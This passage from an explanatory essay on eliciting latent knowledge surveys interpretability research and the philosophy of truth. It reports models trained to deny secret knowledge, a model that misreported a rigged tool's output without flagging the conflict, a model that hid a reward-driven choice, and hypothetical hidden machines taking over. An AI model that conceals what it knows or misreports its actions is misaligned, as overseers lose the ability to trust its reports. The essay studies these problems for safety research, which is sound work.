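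No AI in these experiments was trying to evade detection, and the models had at most 7 billion parameters. The program also has a built-in fact, stated in the testers' own terms, about whether the list contains a "Diamond". In the stories, the "truth" about the profit was GPT-4's answer to a question about it, so a perfect detector would have matched another model's answer.

### Questioning a model's internal states

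A probe answers one question, and someone has to train a new one for the next. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's internal states, or activations. They record an activation v from the target model and add it to the oracle's own internal state h at a placeholder in the question:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

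The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the vector the researchers insert has the same length as the state it is added to. The question can be in plain English, such as "Is this sentiment positive?"

The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the target model had received, some were yes-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. The researchers then tried the oracles on models that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had trained to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One kind gives replies suited to a woman but denies knowing that the user is female. Another gives hints about a secret word but never says it.

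An oracle named the secret word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. It uncovered a coded instruction in 59 per cent, compared with 52. The oracles' training data had included no activations from models with this sort of extra training, so they had generalised well beyond it. They could also interpret the difference between a model's activations before and after it was trained on bad advice. They typically let an auditor identify the subject of the advice, such as risky investments, but not conclude that anything was wrong with the model.

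However, Cywiński and colleagues got their best results without looking inside the models. They wrote the beginning of a text, such as "The secret is", and let the model complete it. The oracles matched or beat the best of these external methods on only two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

An oracle can also seem to read a model's knowledge when it is only reading the text the model is processing. Activations carry a lot of information about that text, so the oracle might reconstruct it and answer as any reader would, which would make it a kind of human simulator. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. The oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time for the three open models, against 5 per cent without oracle training, and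 35 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models answered over 80 per cent of such questions correctly, though they did little better than chance when the same facts were put as yes-no questions.

The oracles often guess wrong, and they usually give an answer even when they have little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence gives no useful signal of whether its answer is right. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in four ways to reduce invented and vague answers. This made the oracles much more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

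A secret word, a user's gender and a favourite food are all things people have words for. The oracles have shown that a model can know something it denies knowing, which is a result about honesty. All the oracles' training answers were also in human terms, so they had no examples of a state that human terms describe badly.

### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

A more recent method does without such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The first writes a description z of an activation h, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average squared error:

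L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second model does no better than always predicting the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation exactly. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached values between 0.6 and 0.8.

This method resembles the most popular prizewinning idea for eliciting latent knowledge, which was to reward a reporter whose answers helped a second AI. Testers don't have to know in advance what an activation is about, so the method could in principle pick up a concept they lack. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the method uses an English description where an ordinary autoencoder would learn its own code. Like the Jacobian lens, it may therefore miss a concept with no English name.

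Some descriptions do capture what guides the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to continue a rhyme about someone grabbing a carrot, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the two. About half the time, the new line ended in a word like "mouse" or "house".

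In a stricter test, a user asked for an odd number, but the instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. The change didn't mention odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured something the model was using to choose.

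The descriptions also contain many made-up claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which claims about a text's theme were right 64 per cent of the time, claims about named people or things 28 per cent, and claims about details 24 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs over several neighbouring words. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out that a description may also be wrong because it reflects information from the describing model rather than from the activation.

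The training signal is part of the cause, because a false description can be nearly as good as a true one for rebuilding an activation. Before the main training, the describing model learns from summaries that Claude writes. In *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, the experimenters told Claude to make every statement in these summaries false. The resulting autoencoder explained 68 per cent of the variance, against 70 per cent for a normal one, although a judge rated only 0.7 per cent of its claims as plausible. Even for the normal autoencoder, the share of claims rated plausible fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent as it learned to rebuild activations.

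Much of the score may come from quoting the last word of the text, which even the false summaries usually got right. An autoencoder trained only on the part of the summaries about that word reached 0.67. The false statements were loosely related to the text, so they may also have worked as a code of the kind the Alignment Research Center had warned about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by rewording descriptions or translating them into French, and the second model could still rebuild the activations almost as well. This is evidence against a code in the choice of words, but a false statement translated into French remains false and can still carry the same information.

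The experiment with false summaries used one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters and a small training set, and better methods may produce fewer false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims, partly by using activations from several layers and positions. They tested whether the descriptions revealed latent knowledge, whether they showed that a hint had misled the model, and whether they exposed a silent fabrication. Results on every test improved early in training, but long training could make some of them worse.

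All these accuracy figures are for claims about the text, which a judge can read. These tests can't show whether a strange-sounding description of an unfamiliar concept is an invention or the best available translation.

### How a model says it adds

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

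In this small, observed case, a model described how people do sums instead of how it did them. This is probably because it learned to explain sums from text written by people but learned to do them by whatever method gave the right answers, and nothing in its training compared the explanations with the method.

This doesn't show that the model lied. There is no evidence that it represented its two paths in a form it could report, and if it didn't, the schoolbook account may have been its honest best guess. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that models can often estimate whether their answers are correct, but a model could do this well without knowing how it reached them. The case also concerns the model's own workings rather than a hidden fact about the world, and the model got the sum right. Its method differed from the one people learn, but the researchers could still describe it in a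 few words using human concepts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a clearer sign of a discrepancy inside a model with another sum. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve it using a tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions of its activations, and a separate tracing method, suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool ran. References to deception appeared only at the misreported answer, so the researchers think the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive. Its "491" was true and honest as an answer to the sum, but false as a report of what the tool had returned.

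### Separating a claim from the fact that someone made it

Language models learn from text in which true and false claims look alike. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a different kind of system, a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would look for theories that explain its data and use them to assign probabilities to the answers to questions. It would treat the appearance of a sentence p in a text as an observation about the text's author, and would have to infer separately whether p is true.

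By Bayes' rule, the probability of p after some source A has asserted it is:

P(p | A says p) = P(A says p | p) × P(p) / P(A says p)

Suppose p is "bleeding cures fever", and a system gives it a probability of 10 per cent before reading any medical books. If sixteenth-century physicians would recommend bleeding 95 per cent of the time if it worked and 90 per cent of the time if it didn't, reading one recommendation raises the probability only to about 10.5 per cent. The system could be certain that the physician said p and still think p is probably false. A model that only imitates text has no built-in way to separate whether someone said p from whether p is true.

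The proposal is meant to address the human simulator problem. "The owner believes that the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is safe" would be different statements with different probabilities. Experiments with the quirky models suggest that a network can represent both what someone would say and what is true, but they don't test the proposal, because nobody had rewritten the models' training data in this way. The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't report a trained Scientist AI.

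The difficulty is how the system learns what the bare statement p means, since almost everything in its data is something somebody wrote. Developers could mark some statements as simply true, such as proved theorems and reliable measurements, but like the labels in the SmartVault, these would also fit what well-informed people would say. A defender could reply that the diamond's presence would explain the camera image, the readings of other sensors and the owner's belief all at once. This is a good reason to expect a system that really searches for the best explanation of its data to distinguish p from "A says p". But it works only if the best explanation contains diamonds. If the system explains the same data by variables with no human names, someone still has to connect p to them, and keeping "A says p" separate from p doesn't do that.

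## Could an ideal human verdict define the true answer?

Developers who can't connect "the diamond is safe" to an AI's variables might try to define the true answer without mentioning them. They could count an answer as true if people would reach it under good enough conditions, with all the evidence, plenty of time and whatever help they needed. This idealised verdict can draw on more than the evidence at hand, which is all a human simulator's answer reflects. A faked camera image may convince the SmartVault's owner that the diamond is safe, but if he opened the vault and looked, he would conclude that it was gone.

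### The end of inquiry

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a definition of this kind in 1878, when he wrote that we mean by "the truth" "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), he meant by "fated" only that the agreement was sure to come, and he later put less weight on everyone's agreeing. By 1908 he held that truth is what would satisfy inquirers if they pushed their inquiry to its limit, whether or not anyone ever does.

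Peirce thought the correspondence theory was correct only in name, because it doesn't help anybody find or defend a true belief. His own definition at least describes a process that developers could partly carry out, using the results as labels.

But some facts leave too little evidence for any inquiry to recover. Suppose the owner had an odd number of coins in his pocket when he first opened the vault. Nobody counted them, and he spent them the same day. Investigators might work forever without learning that the number was odd. Cheryl Misak, who defends a version of Peirce's view, requires only that a true belief would withstand doubt if we inquired as far as we fruitfully could. Her version doesn't need science to come to an end, but we still couldn't use it to determine whether the number of coins was odd.

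Hilary Putnam once identified truth with what people would be warranted in asserting under ideal conditions. He gave this up in the 1990s, partly because he couldn't explain how anyone would know which conditions were ideal or whether they had been met. Judging them from outside every human theory would require a "God's Eye Point of View", which he thought impossible, and judging them by our current theory would be circular. The diamond's owner would face the same difficulty if a thief replaced it with a fake that passed every test the owner knew. His conditions would not be ideal, but he could learn this only by learning that the diamond was fake. If "ideal" just means "whatever would lead him to the right answer", the definition is correct but useless, because it relies on the right answer it was supposed to define.

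### Funny jokes and infected blood

For some questions, a human verdict seems to settle the matter without this difficulty. A joke could hardly be funny if nobody would laugh at it in any circumstances. In 1989, the philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts of this kind. The usual example is colour. A thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions, and anyone who understands the word can know this without doing an experiment.

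An "if and only if" statement doesn't specify which side explains the other. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. Euthyphro thinks the actions are pious because the gods love them, while Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. Similarly, a good laboratory reports a virus when and only when the blood contains one, and the virus's presence explains the report rather than the reverse.

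Crispin Wright developed a test for telling the two kinds of concept apart, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* sets out in detail. We start by describing good conditions for judging whether x is F, then write:

if the conditions are good, then (x is F if and only if the judge believes that x is F)

The judge's verdict determines whether x is F only if this statement meets four requirements. Here they are applied to "is red" and "contains a virus":

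| Requirement | "is red" | "contains a virus" |
|---|---|---|
| People can know the statement just by understanding the concept. | Yes. | No. Only experience can show that a test detects the virus. |
| The conditions are more than "whatever it takes to be right". | Yes. They include daylight, normal eyesight and attention. | Only if they name a real test. "A test that never fails" is right by definition. |
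| The conditions don't assume facts about which things are F. | Yes. None of them mentions the object's colour. | Doubtful. Laboratories check a test on samples they already know to be infected. |
| Nothing else explains the match better. | Yes, in Wright's view. | No. The virus explains the verdict. |

Wright contrasts colour with shape. To judge by eye that a surface is square, a person has to see it from several positions, which assumes that it keeps its shape as they move. Several observers looking at once could avoid this assumption. But people also define a square by its equal sides and right angles. Only experience shows that what looks square will also measure as square, and people trust the measurement when it conflicts with how the surface looks.

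The last requirement matters because a verdict can be reliable without making the answer true. People are hardly ever wrong about whether they are in pain, but according to Wright this is because they feel the pain directly, not because their judgement creates it.

For response-dependent concepts, the verdicts that count are those of people as they actually are. If everyone became colour-blind tomorrow, grass would still be green. If we treat "funny" the same way, an AI can't make its answer about a joke true by changing what people laugh at.

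In *Response-Dependence Theories*, Philip Pettit (2005) gives human responses a smaller role. On his account, "red" may name a physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light, and human responses explain only why the word names that property and not another. This lets us say that a tomato looks red because it is red, which is harder to say if redness is only a disposition to look red. If Pettit is right, once human reactions had shown which property to measure, an AI could measure it and answer without predicting anyone's reaction.

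Even when the ideal verdict is the standard, a human simulator can get the answer wrong. Suppose a white vase in the vault stands under a red lamp that the camera doesn't show. A person watching the video would call the vase red but would call it white in daylight. The AI has to use its information about the lamp to predict the daylight verdict.

### Truths that nobody will ever know

If truth is whatever people would conclude under ideal conditions, it seems that people could know every truth. In 1963, the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that if every truth can be known, then every truth is in fact known, which is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) lists Peirce's and Putnam's theories among those the proof arguably threatens.

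Let Kp mean that somebody knows p at some time. The assumption is that if p is true, then it is possible that Kp. Now let p be the fact that the owner had an odd number of coins, which nobody ever knows. The proof runs as follows:

1. Since p is true and nobody ever knows it, the longer statement "p and not Kp" is also true.
2. By the assumption, somebody could know this longer statement.
3. Suppose somebody does. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them, so this person knows p, and also knows "not Kp".
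4. People can know only what is true, so "not Kp" is true.
5. But this person knows p, so Kp is true as well, which is a contradiction.
6. Therefore nobody could know the longer statement, which contradicts step 2.

The same reasoning applies to any unknown truth, so if every truth is knowable, every truth is known by somebody at some time.

Timothy Williamson pointed out that defenders of knowability could adopt intuitionistic logic, in which "it is not the case that not q" doesn't imply q. They would then have to accept only that no truth is unknown, and they could deny that every truth is known. But they would still have to accept that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. Since nobody ever learns whether the number of coins was odd or even, they would have to conclude that the number was neither.

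Dorothy Edgington suggested that someone in a different possible situation could know what is true in ours. For example, someone in a situation where the coins were counted might know that in our situation the number was odd and nobody counted them. Williamson objected that nothing connects such a person to our situation, so it is unclear how they could have thoughts about it in particular.

Neil Tennant would limit the assumption to statements that people can know without contradiction. Critics object that this limit serves only to avoid the paradox. Tennant replied that philosophers often restrict their principles in this way, and that the interesting dispute is about whether ordinary facts can be unknowable. His reply seems right for most questions people would ask an AI, since answers like "the diamond is in the vault" don't mention what anyone knows.

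The owner may need an answer of Fitch's kind, though. When the AI considers a plan, the true prediction might be that a thief will swap the diamond and no one will ever know. No human verdict could match this prediction, because anyone who discovered the swap would make its second half false. The AI can still help by saying that a thief will swap the diamond and that nobody would find out without being told.

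### When the investigation changes the answer

Fitch published his proof to protect his own theory of value from a related problem. The mistake is to define something by what would happen under certain conditions when bringing about those conditions would change the thing being defined. Shope (1978) named it in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* and found it in the work of many philosophers, including in John Rawls's definition of "good".

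For example, a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in a dark room. To judge its colour properly, somebody has to turn on the light, and the chameleon then turns green. The verdict under good conditions is "green", though the chameleon was red in the dark.

Wright puts the good conditions at the front of his statement to avoid this problem. When the light is on, the chameleon is green and people judge that it is green, so the two sides match. But the statement no longer covers the chameleon in the dark, which somebody may have asked about. It would also fail if the verdict changed the thing being judged, for instance if the chameleon changed colour whenever somebody made up their mind about it.

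Suppose the owner asks whether the vault is sealed. If he opens it to find out, he breaks the seal, and the verdict will be that it isn't sealed. He could ask instead whether it was sealed at noon, and then examine the broken seal at one o'clock. Similarly, if he asks whether he knows enough to choose a new camera, an ideally informed version of him would know enough, but that version could be asked whether the actual owner does. The revised questions work because the state of the seal at noon and the owner's present ignorance don't depend on the later verdict, so the verdict is evidence of the true answer and doesn't determine it.

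### When the order of the evidence matters

An ideal verdict can define the true answer only if the ideal conditions lead to a single verdict. Suppose the owner starts out thinking the diamond is equally likely to be safe or stolen. One sensor reading is four times as likely if the diamond is safe, and another is eight times as likely if it is stolen. After he has seen both readings, in either order, the odds of safe to stolen are 4 to 8, which gives a one-third probability that the diamond is safe.

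But suppose he stops investigating when he is at least 80 per cent sure. If he sees the reassuring reading first, he reaches 80 per cent and concludes that the diamond is safe. If he sees the alarming one first, he reaches 89 per cent and concludes that somebody has stolen it. An AI could therefore determine his verdict by controlling which reading he sees first.

A defender of Peirce would say that he stopped too soon, which seems a sufficient answer for a question about the diamond. But more evidence doesn't help when the order in which it arrives changes what a word means, as with the islanders' word "ave". Their verdict on whether an aeroplane is an ave depends on whether they first see it in the air or on the ground, even though they end up with the same evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar worry from Frank Jackson and Pettit, who accept that observers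 may fail to converge on any property even under favourable conditions. It would be reasonable to let the ideal verdict settle such a question only if every fair order of the evidence leads to it, and otherwise to call the question undecided.

### Giving people better models

Christiano and colleagues consider a version of the ideal verdict that developers might partly produce. AI assistants would help people learn about the world by suggesting hypotheses, designing experiments and explaining the results. People would then use what they learned to operate the SmartVault and label what happened. Several proposals aim to make such assistants trustworthy by repeatedly dividing hard tasks until people can check the smallest pieces directly. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works.

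Their objection is that explaining a discovery to people may take more computation than finding it by gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might need far more computation to train.

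This matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that costs only slightly more than training an AI without it, so that developers have little incentive to skip it. On that budget, people might not come to understand everything the AI does. A reporter that gave the best conclusion people could reach on the budget would match all the labels, then miss any tampering that relied on something people hadn't learned. Christiano and colleagues allow that somebody might prove that people can learn whatever gradient descent can, at similar cost. Even without such a proof, the objection shows only that developers may be unable to afford the verdict they would need for training. People could still catch up eventually, so the objection doesn't refute Peirce's definition.

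Imitative generalization is a proposal for closing this gap by giving people the best model that gradient descent can find. A computer considers possible changes z to people's model of the world and learns to predict how well people, with AI help, would predict the data after adopting each change. It then looks for the change with the highest score, which is roughly:

score(z) = log P(data | z) + log P(z)

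Here P(data | z) is the probability people would give the data if they adopted the change, and P(z) is how plausible they find the change beforehand. If a new theory of transistors makes the data 1,000 times more probable, but people find it 100 times less plausible than their old theory, it still scores ten times higher. People could then recognise an attack on the camera's memory that they couldn't recognise before, without changing what they mean by "diamond".

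Christiano and colleagues reply that the best model may contain no "diamond". The search selects for good predictions, and a model might predict the video best with variables that don't correspond to familiar objects. People who adopted such a model could label what the camera showed, but they would have no obvious way to say where the diamond was. The word might also remain in the model with a new meaning, which would be just as bad, or worse if nobody noticed.

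This resembles the conditional fallacy, except that improving the judges changes their concepts rather than the diamond. The improved judges can no longer answer the question they were asked, even though their predictions are excellent.

### Recognising the right match

People might still be able to work out what the new model means. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us its code, along with a program that turns it into a video in which we can see ourselves walking and talking. Discovering the rules in that code by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. But with the code, we might find the parts that correspond to familiar things within a few years, and the right correspondence might "click into place". If people could recognise it that easily, developers could perhaps use those people's judgement to train a reporter.

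Christiano and colleagues aren't satisfied with this hope, because they want to describe how people would recognise the correct match in any model. Without such a description, they say, they are back at "square one", where a person with AI assistants is trying to use a model that makes excellent predictions to find out where the diamond is. Developers who search for a reporter that agrees with people's labels may again find a human simulator, though one that imitates better-informed people.

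The feeling that a match has clicked would be better evidence in some cases than in others. With the aliens' code, people could change one part, watch the result in the video and check thousands of familiar objects at once, so a wrong match would probably fail somewhere. But a match between "diamond" and the camera's image of a diamond could seem obviously right too, and people could discover the error only by testing the match on fakes they know about.

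### What the verdict can settle

A truthful answer depends on both the state of the world and the translation map, and a human verdict has more authority over the map. If the owner says that by "the diamond" he means the stone and not a perfect copy, we have little reason to overrule him. Wright would treat such statements as correct unless the speaker's later use of the word conflicts with them. As *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) explains, Paul Boghossian objected that a judgement must have content before it can determine anything, so judgements can't be the source of all content. That is a serious problem for a general theory of meaning, but the owner only needs to settle what one word means, using others he already understands.

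An ideal human verdict can define the true answer to whether two joined lumps of clay count as two things. If people knew exactly how the lumps were joined and still agreed on "two", it is hard to see what could make them wrong. But if they agreed that a blood sample contained no virus, they could all be wrong, however carefully they had looked. Their agreement would only be evidence about the sample, as reliable as the tests they had used.

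In some cases, the verdict isn't even evidence of the true answer. If an AI can make every instrument give the same readings whether or not the diamond is there, people will reach the same conclusion either way, and more time or reflection won't help. The verdict also isn't evidence if the improved model has left people without the concept the question uses.

Moral questions are harder to classify. Wright argues that we can't describe a good judge of whether a remark was cruel without requiring the judge to have suitable moral views, and this assumes some of the answers the verdict was supposed to supply. So he doesn't think human judgement determines moral qualities as it does colours, but he doesn't class them with shapes either. If an AI predicted what well-informed people would think of the remark, the asker would still have to decide whether to trust those people's moral judgement.

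## Can a true answer in our terms leave out what matters?

An AI could translate its conclusions into human concepts correctly and still leave out something its users would want to know. The translation map c gives results only in concepts people have, so it drops whatever those concepts don't cover. If people have no concept of bacteria, for example, they can learn from the translation that Alice is sick but not that bacteria are living in her lungs.

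### The tiny machines

Christiano imagines an AI whose plan involves building tiny machines that people have no concept of. The machines could easily overpower everyone, and computers made from them are really steering the future, but people's lives look normal so far. The map c turns this into a history that contains only people, buildings and other familiar things. In that history people run their own affairs, so the answer to "Are we in control?" is "yes".

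We might object that this answer is false, because being in control means nothing else could take over. People can understand "something could overpower you" without having a word for the machines, so a better map might have kept that fact. But whether we call the answer false or incomplete, the AI could reach it by translating every familiar object correctly.

Christiano originally expected this to be a severe problem. He now tentatively thinks it isn't, because events people can't understand are harmful only if they have consequences people can understand. If the machines injure people or cut off their food, the AI can report the injuries or hunger without describing the machines. If people stay safe and keep thinking well, they will eventually learn about the machines and can decide for themselves whether they are in control.

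The machines might interfere with that thinking by slightly altering seemingly random events in people's brains, so that people choose to make more paperclips. Each event would still look random, but together they would favour paperclips. If someone made 100 choices that should have been toss-ups, the probability of choosing paperclips at least 70 times by chance would be about 1 in 25,000. An AI that knew about the bias could report it, and people could conclude that something had gone wrong with their thinking without learning how the machines worked.

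The AI might also not know what the machines will do decades from now. Christiano replies that if an AI can use the machines to cause trouble, or can prevent such trouble, it must be reasoning about their long-term effects in some way. Developers then need to get honest answers from that reasoning, which is hard for reasons other than the unfamiliar concepts. His argument assumes the AI working for people is as capable as any AI it competes with.

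### Narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues limit their goal to what they call narrow elicitation. They want the AI to answer questions that already mean something to the asker and that have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understands what is happening. The AI doesn't have to explain new concepts, settle borderline cases, or report important events that people have no way to ask about.

Many of these questions are about why something looks the way it does. Suppose a chair looks the same at 7:05 and 7:06. An AI that models the world only as changing fields should still say that it is the same chair, because this is how people explain its unchanged appearance. The explanation that nothing has happened to the chair would be false if somebody had swapped it for an identical one. It would also be false if they had replaced the chair one small piece at a time, even though people might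 disagree about whether it was still the same chair. The AI can therefore give a useful answer without settling what makes a chair the same.

Another example shows how much the AI may leave out. Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because a tiny machine has influenced one of his neurons. Christiano and colleagues would accept "chance" as the explanation, since people have no better account of such choices. But suppose she asks him for the capital of France, and he says "Paris" because a machine has replaced part of his brain and worked out the answer. It would then be false to say that he said "Paris" because he had learned it at school. The AI has to rule out that explanation, but it doesn't have to give the correct one.

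Christiano and colleagues apply the same test to a word from a false theory. If people think miasma causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, unless someone poisoned the guests. This treats "miasma" as a name for whatever usually causes such outbreaks, whereas the best answer about phlogiston began by denying that it exists. They consider the miasma case too unclear to count for or against a training method.

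"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that narrow answers may be enough, because achieving a good future is like protecting the diamond in its vault example. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can answer the harder questions later. Borderline cases should also be rare in such a future, because if it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

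A chain of decisions would connect these narrow answers to long-term plans. A person considers versions of herself that might exist tomorrow and picks the one she would most trust to decide what happens next. If one version has eaten and another has missed a meal, she will probably pick the first. The AI then predicts whom that version would pick, and so on, and finally takes the action that the last person in the chain would prefer. Someone late in the chain, who may have concepts that nobody has today, would decide questions such as whether an alien form of life has moral value.

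Small mistakes could add up. If each day's choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the process go permanently wrong, the chance over ten years would be about 31 per cent. Christiano and colleagues point out that people already depend on a chain like this, because their daily choices affect who they become. But an AI that searches through many possible tomorrows might find mistakes that people would rarely make by accident.

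### Effects that change the judge

Christiano's claim about consequences is hardest to defend when a hidden event changes the people who will judge its consequences. Suppose a brilliant marketer makes a ten-second advertisement that leads a man, five years after watching it, to devote his life to making paperclips. Nothing that happened to him in between looks wrong. The consequence is easy to understand, but he approves of it by the time it arrives.

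Narrow elicitation isn't designed to detect this kind of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the man's conclusion with those he would have reached after watching other advertisements. Before he watches any, he doesn't care which he sees. If 999 out of 1,000 would leave him thinking a world full of paperclips is a bad outcome, his approval after watching the remaining one should count for very little. Nobody needs to understand how the advertisement works, or even notice that it is manipulative, to make this comparison.

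This comparison requires the AI to say what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently, and Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether a solution for narrow questions would provide such answers. The comparison can also give the wrong result. Suppose most changes to the atmosphere would slowly drive people mad, with no early symptoms. If we compared people's conclusions across all these atmospheres, the conclusions of mad people would be typical, and those of sane people would look like the product of manipulation. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. This works well for air but helps less with a technology that has no close historical counterpart.

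The claim seems right if people judge the consequences before the hidden event has affected their judgement. Even then, they need to know more than what they will come to believe. Suppose a virus will gradually change someone's values, and the AI truthfully tells her that she will want different things in ten years. That is also true of most teenagers, so she can't tell from this answer whether to worry. She needs to know whether the change comes from her own experience and reflection, but the virus may work in ways she has no concepts for.

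### Do new cases require our values?

Some alignment researchers have argued that a method can't reliably extend even concrete concepts to new cases without knowing what people value. They start from an easy set of cases, E₀, that people can answer perfectly, and suppose that a method can use it to train a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. If B₁ is the set of cases in which it answers "yes", developers can add these to the easy set:

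E₁ = E₀ ∪ B₁

Since every "yes" is correct, the larger set contains no errors, and the developers can train another reporter on it. If the method always finds a new case while any remain, the process can't stop until it answers every case correctly, however strange.

The researchers find this conclusion hard to believe, because people extend their concepts partly according to their goals. Suppose the organisers of a paragliding event distinguish licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and a very experienced pilot arrives from abroad without a local licence. Which group he belongs in depends partly on whether the organisers care more about the law or about skill. A method would need information about that priority to extend their concept correctly, but its training data contain only factual questions. The researchers conclude that no method can meet both guarantees, though they haven't proved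 it.

Critics have found several gaps in the argument, including that the reporter could improve forever without learning much. Suppose the question is whether an essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains only short essays. The first reporter might learn to ignore one blank space at the end of a slightly overlong essay, the next might learn to ignore two, and so on. None of them would have to classify a long essay made of actual words. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that the process reaches every case.

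Another gap is that no realistic method could guarantee perfect safety if it also had to answer new cases. If each round had a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing an error, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one would be about 37 per cent. Either guarantee is easy to meet alone, since a reporter that always answers "no" never gives a false "yes", and one that answers at random will sometimes say "yes" outside the easy set. Meeting both at once is hard, and present methods don't yet generalise reliably enough to do it. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested techniques for steering models on tasks that people can't supervise, including techniques that generalise from easy cases to hard ones. None performed reliably well on all three challenges.

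A more basic objection is that the argument begins with cases that have an objective answer but draws its conclusion about cases in which the concept itself has become unclear. Answering every case of the first kind might not require any knowledge of people's values, and we have no reason to expect a guaranteed method for the second kind. When the concept is unclear, a reporter could answer "ambiguous", and the AI could look for plans under which the diamond is unambiguously safe.

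The researchers reply that the reporter would need to know people's values to recognise where to stop. Suppose a plan turns the diamond into its mirror image, atom for atom. The owner probably wouldn't mind. But if a robotic surgeon did the same to a pet dog, every organ would look normal, and the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Both plans make the same geometric change, and only someone who knows what people want from diamonds and dogs can tell which plan goes too far.

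This shows that deciding how far to extend a concept can depend on values, but not that a safe reporter needs to know them. It could answer "ambiguous" about both mirror images, though that would mean rejecting a harmless plan for the diamond. The dog is a greater problem for narrow elicitation, because the AI might defensibly answer "yes" to "Is the dog healthy?" The answer to "Will the dog be able to eat?" is plainly "no", but an owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules has no reason to ask. Christiano's claim protects the owner only if he would understand the consequence and either asks about it or is told by the AI without asking.

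### Describing the fit

An AI that wasn't limited to a fixed map could mention such things. Christiano considers this option for the case where Alice's bacteria are harmless. He thinks it would be better for the AI to explain how the question fits the facts than to count her as either "sick" or "not sick", even if it can't explain its whole model. It could say, for example, "There is something in her lungs that makes some people ill, but it will never give her a cough or a fever." This is like repairing a question about phlogiston, except that "sick" is a good word and only this case is unclear.

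Christiano doesn't think such answers are necessary for safety, but because they seem right, he doubts whether developers should aim for a fixed map at all. These answers would help with the dog and with the tiny machines, since the AI could say, "Nothing is interfering with you now, but something you have no word for could overpower you." Christiano and colleagues deliberately don't ask for such warnings, because they doubt that the training methods they explore could produce them. People can check a "yes" about the diamond in easy cases, but would find it much harder to tell whether a description of something unfamiliar was accurate or merely convincing. Developers could at least check the description's predictions, such as whether Alice ever developed a cough.

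*Constituting What Counts*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that people and AI systems each build a picture of the world from their own situation. The argument draws on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience. The paper recommends that designers stop asking whether an AI can learn the right ontology and instead build a meeting point between the two pictures, so that the AI's reasoning stays answerable to what people care about.

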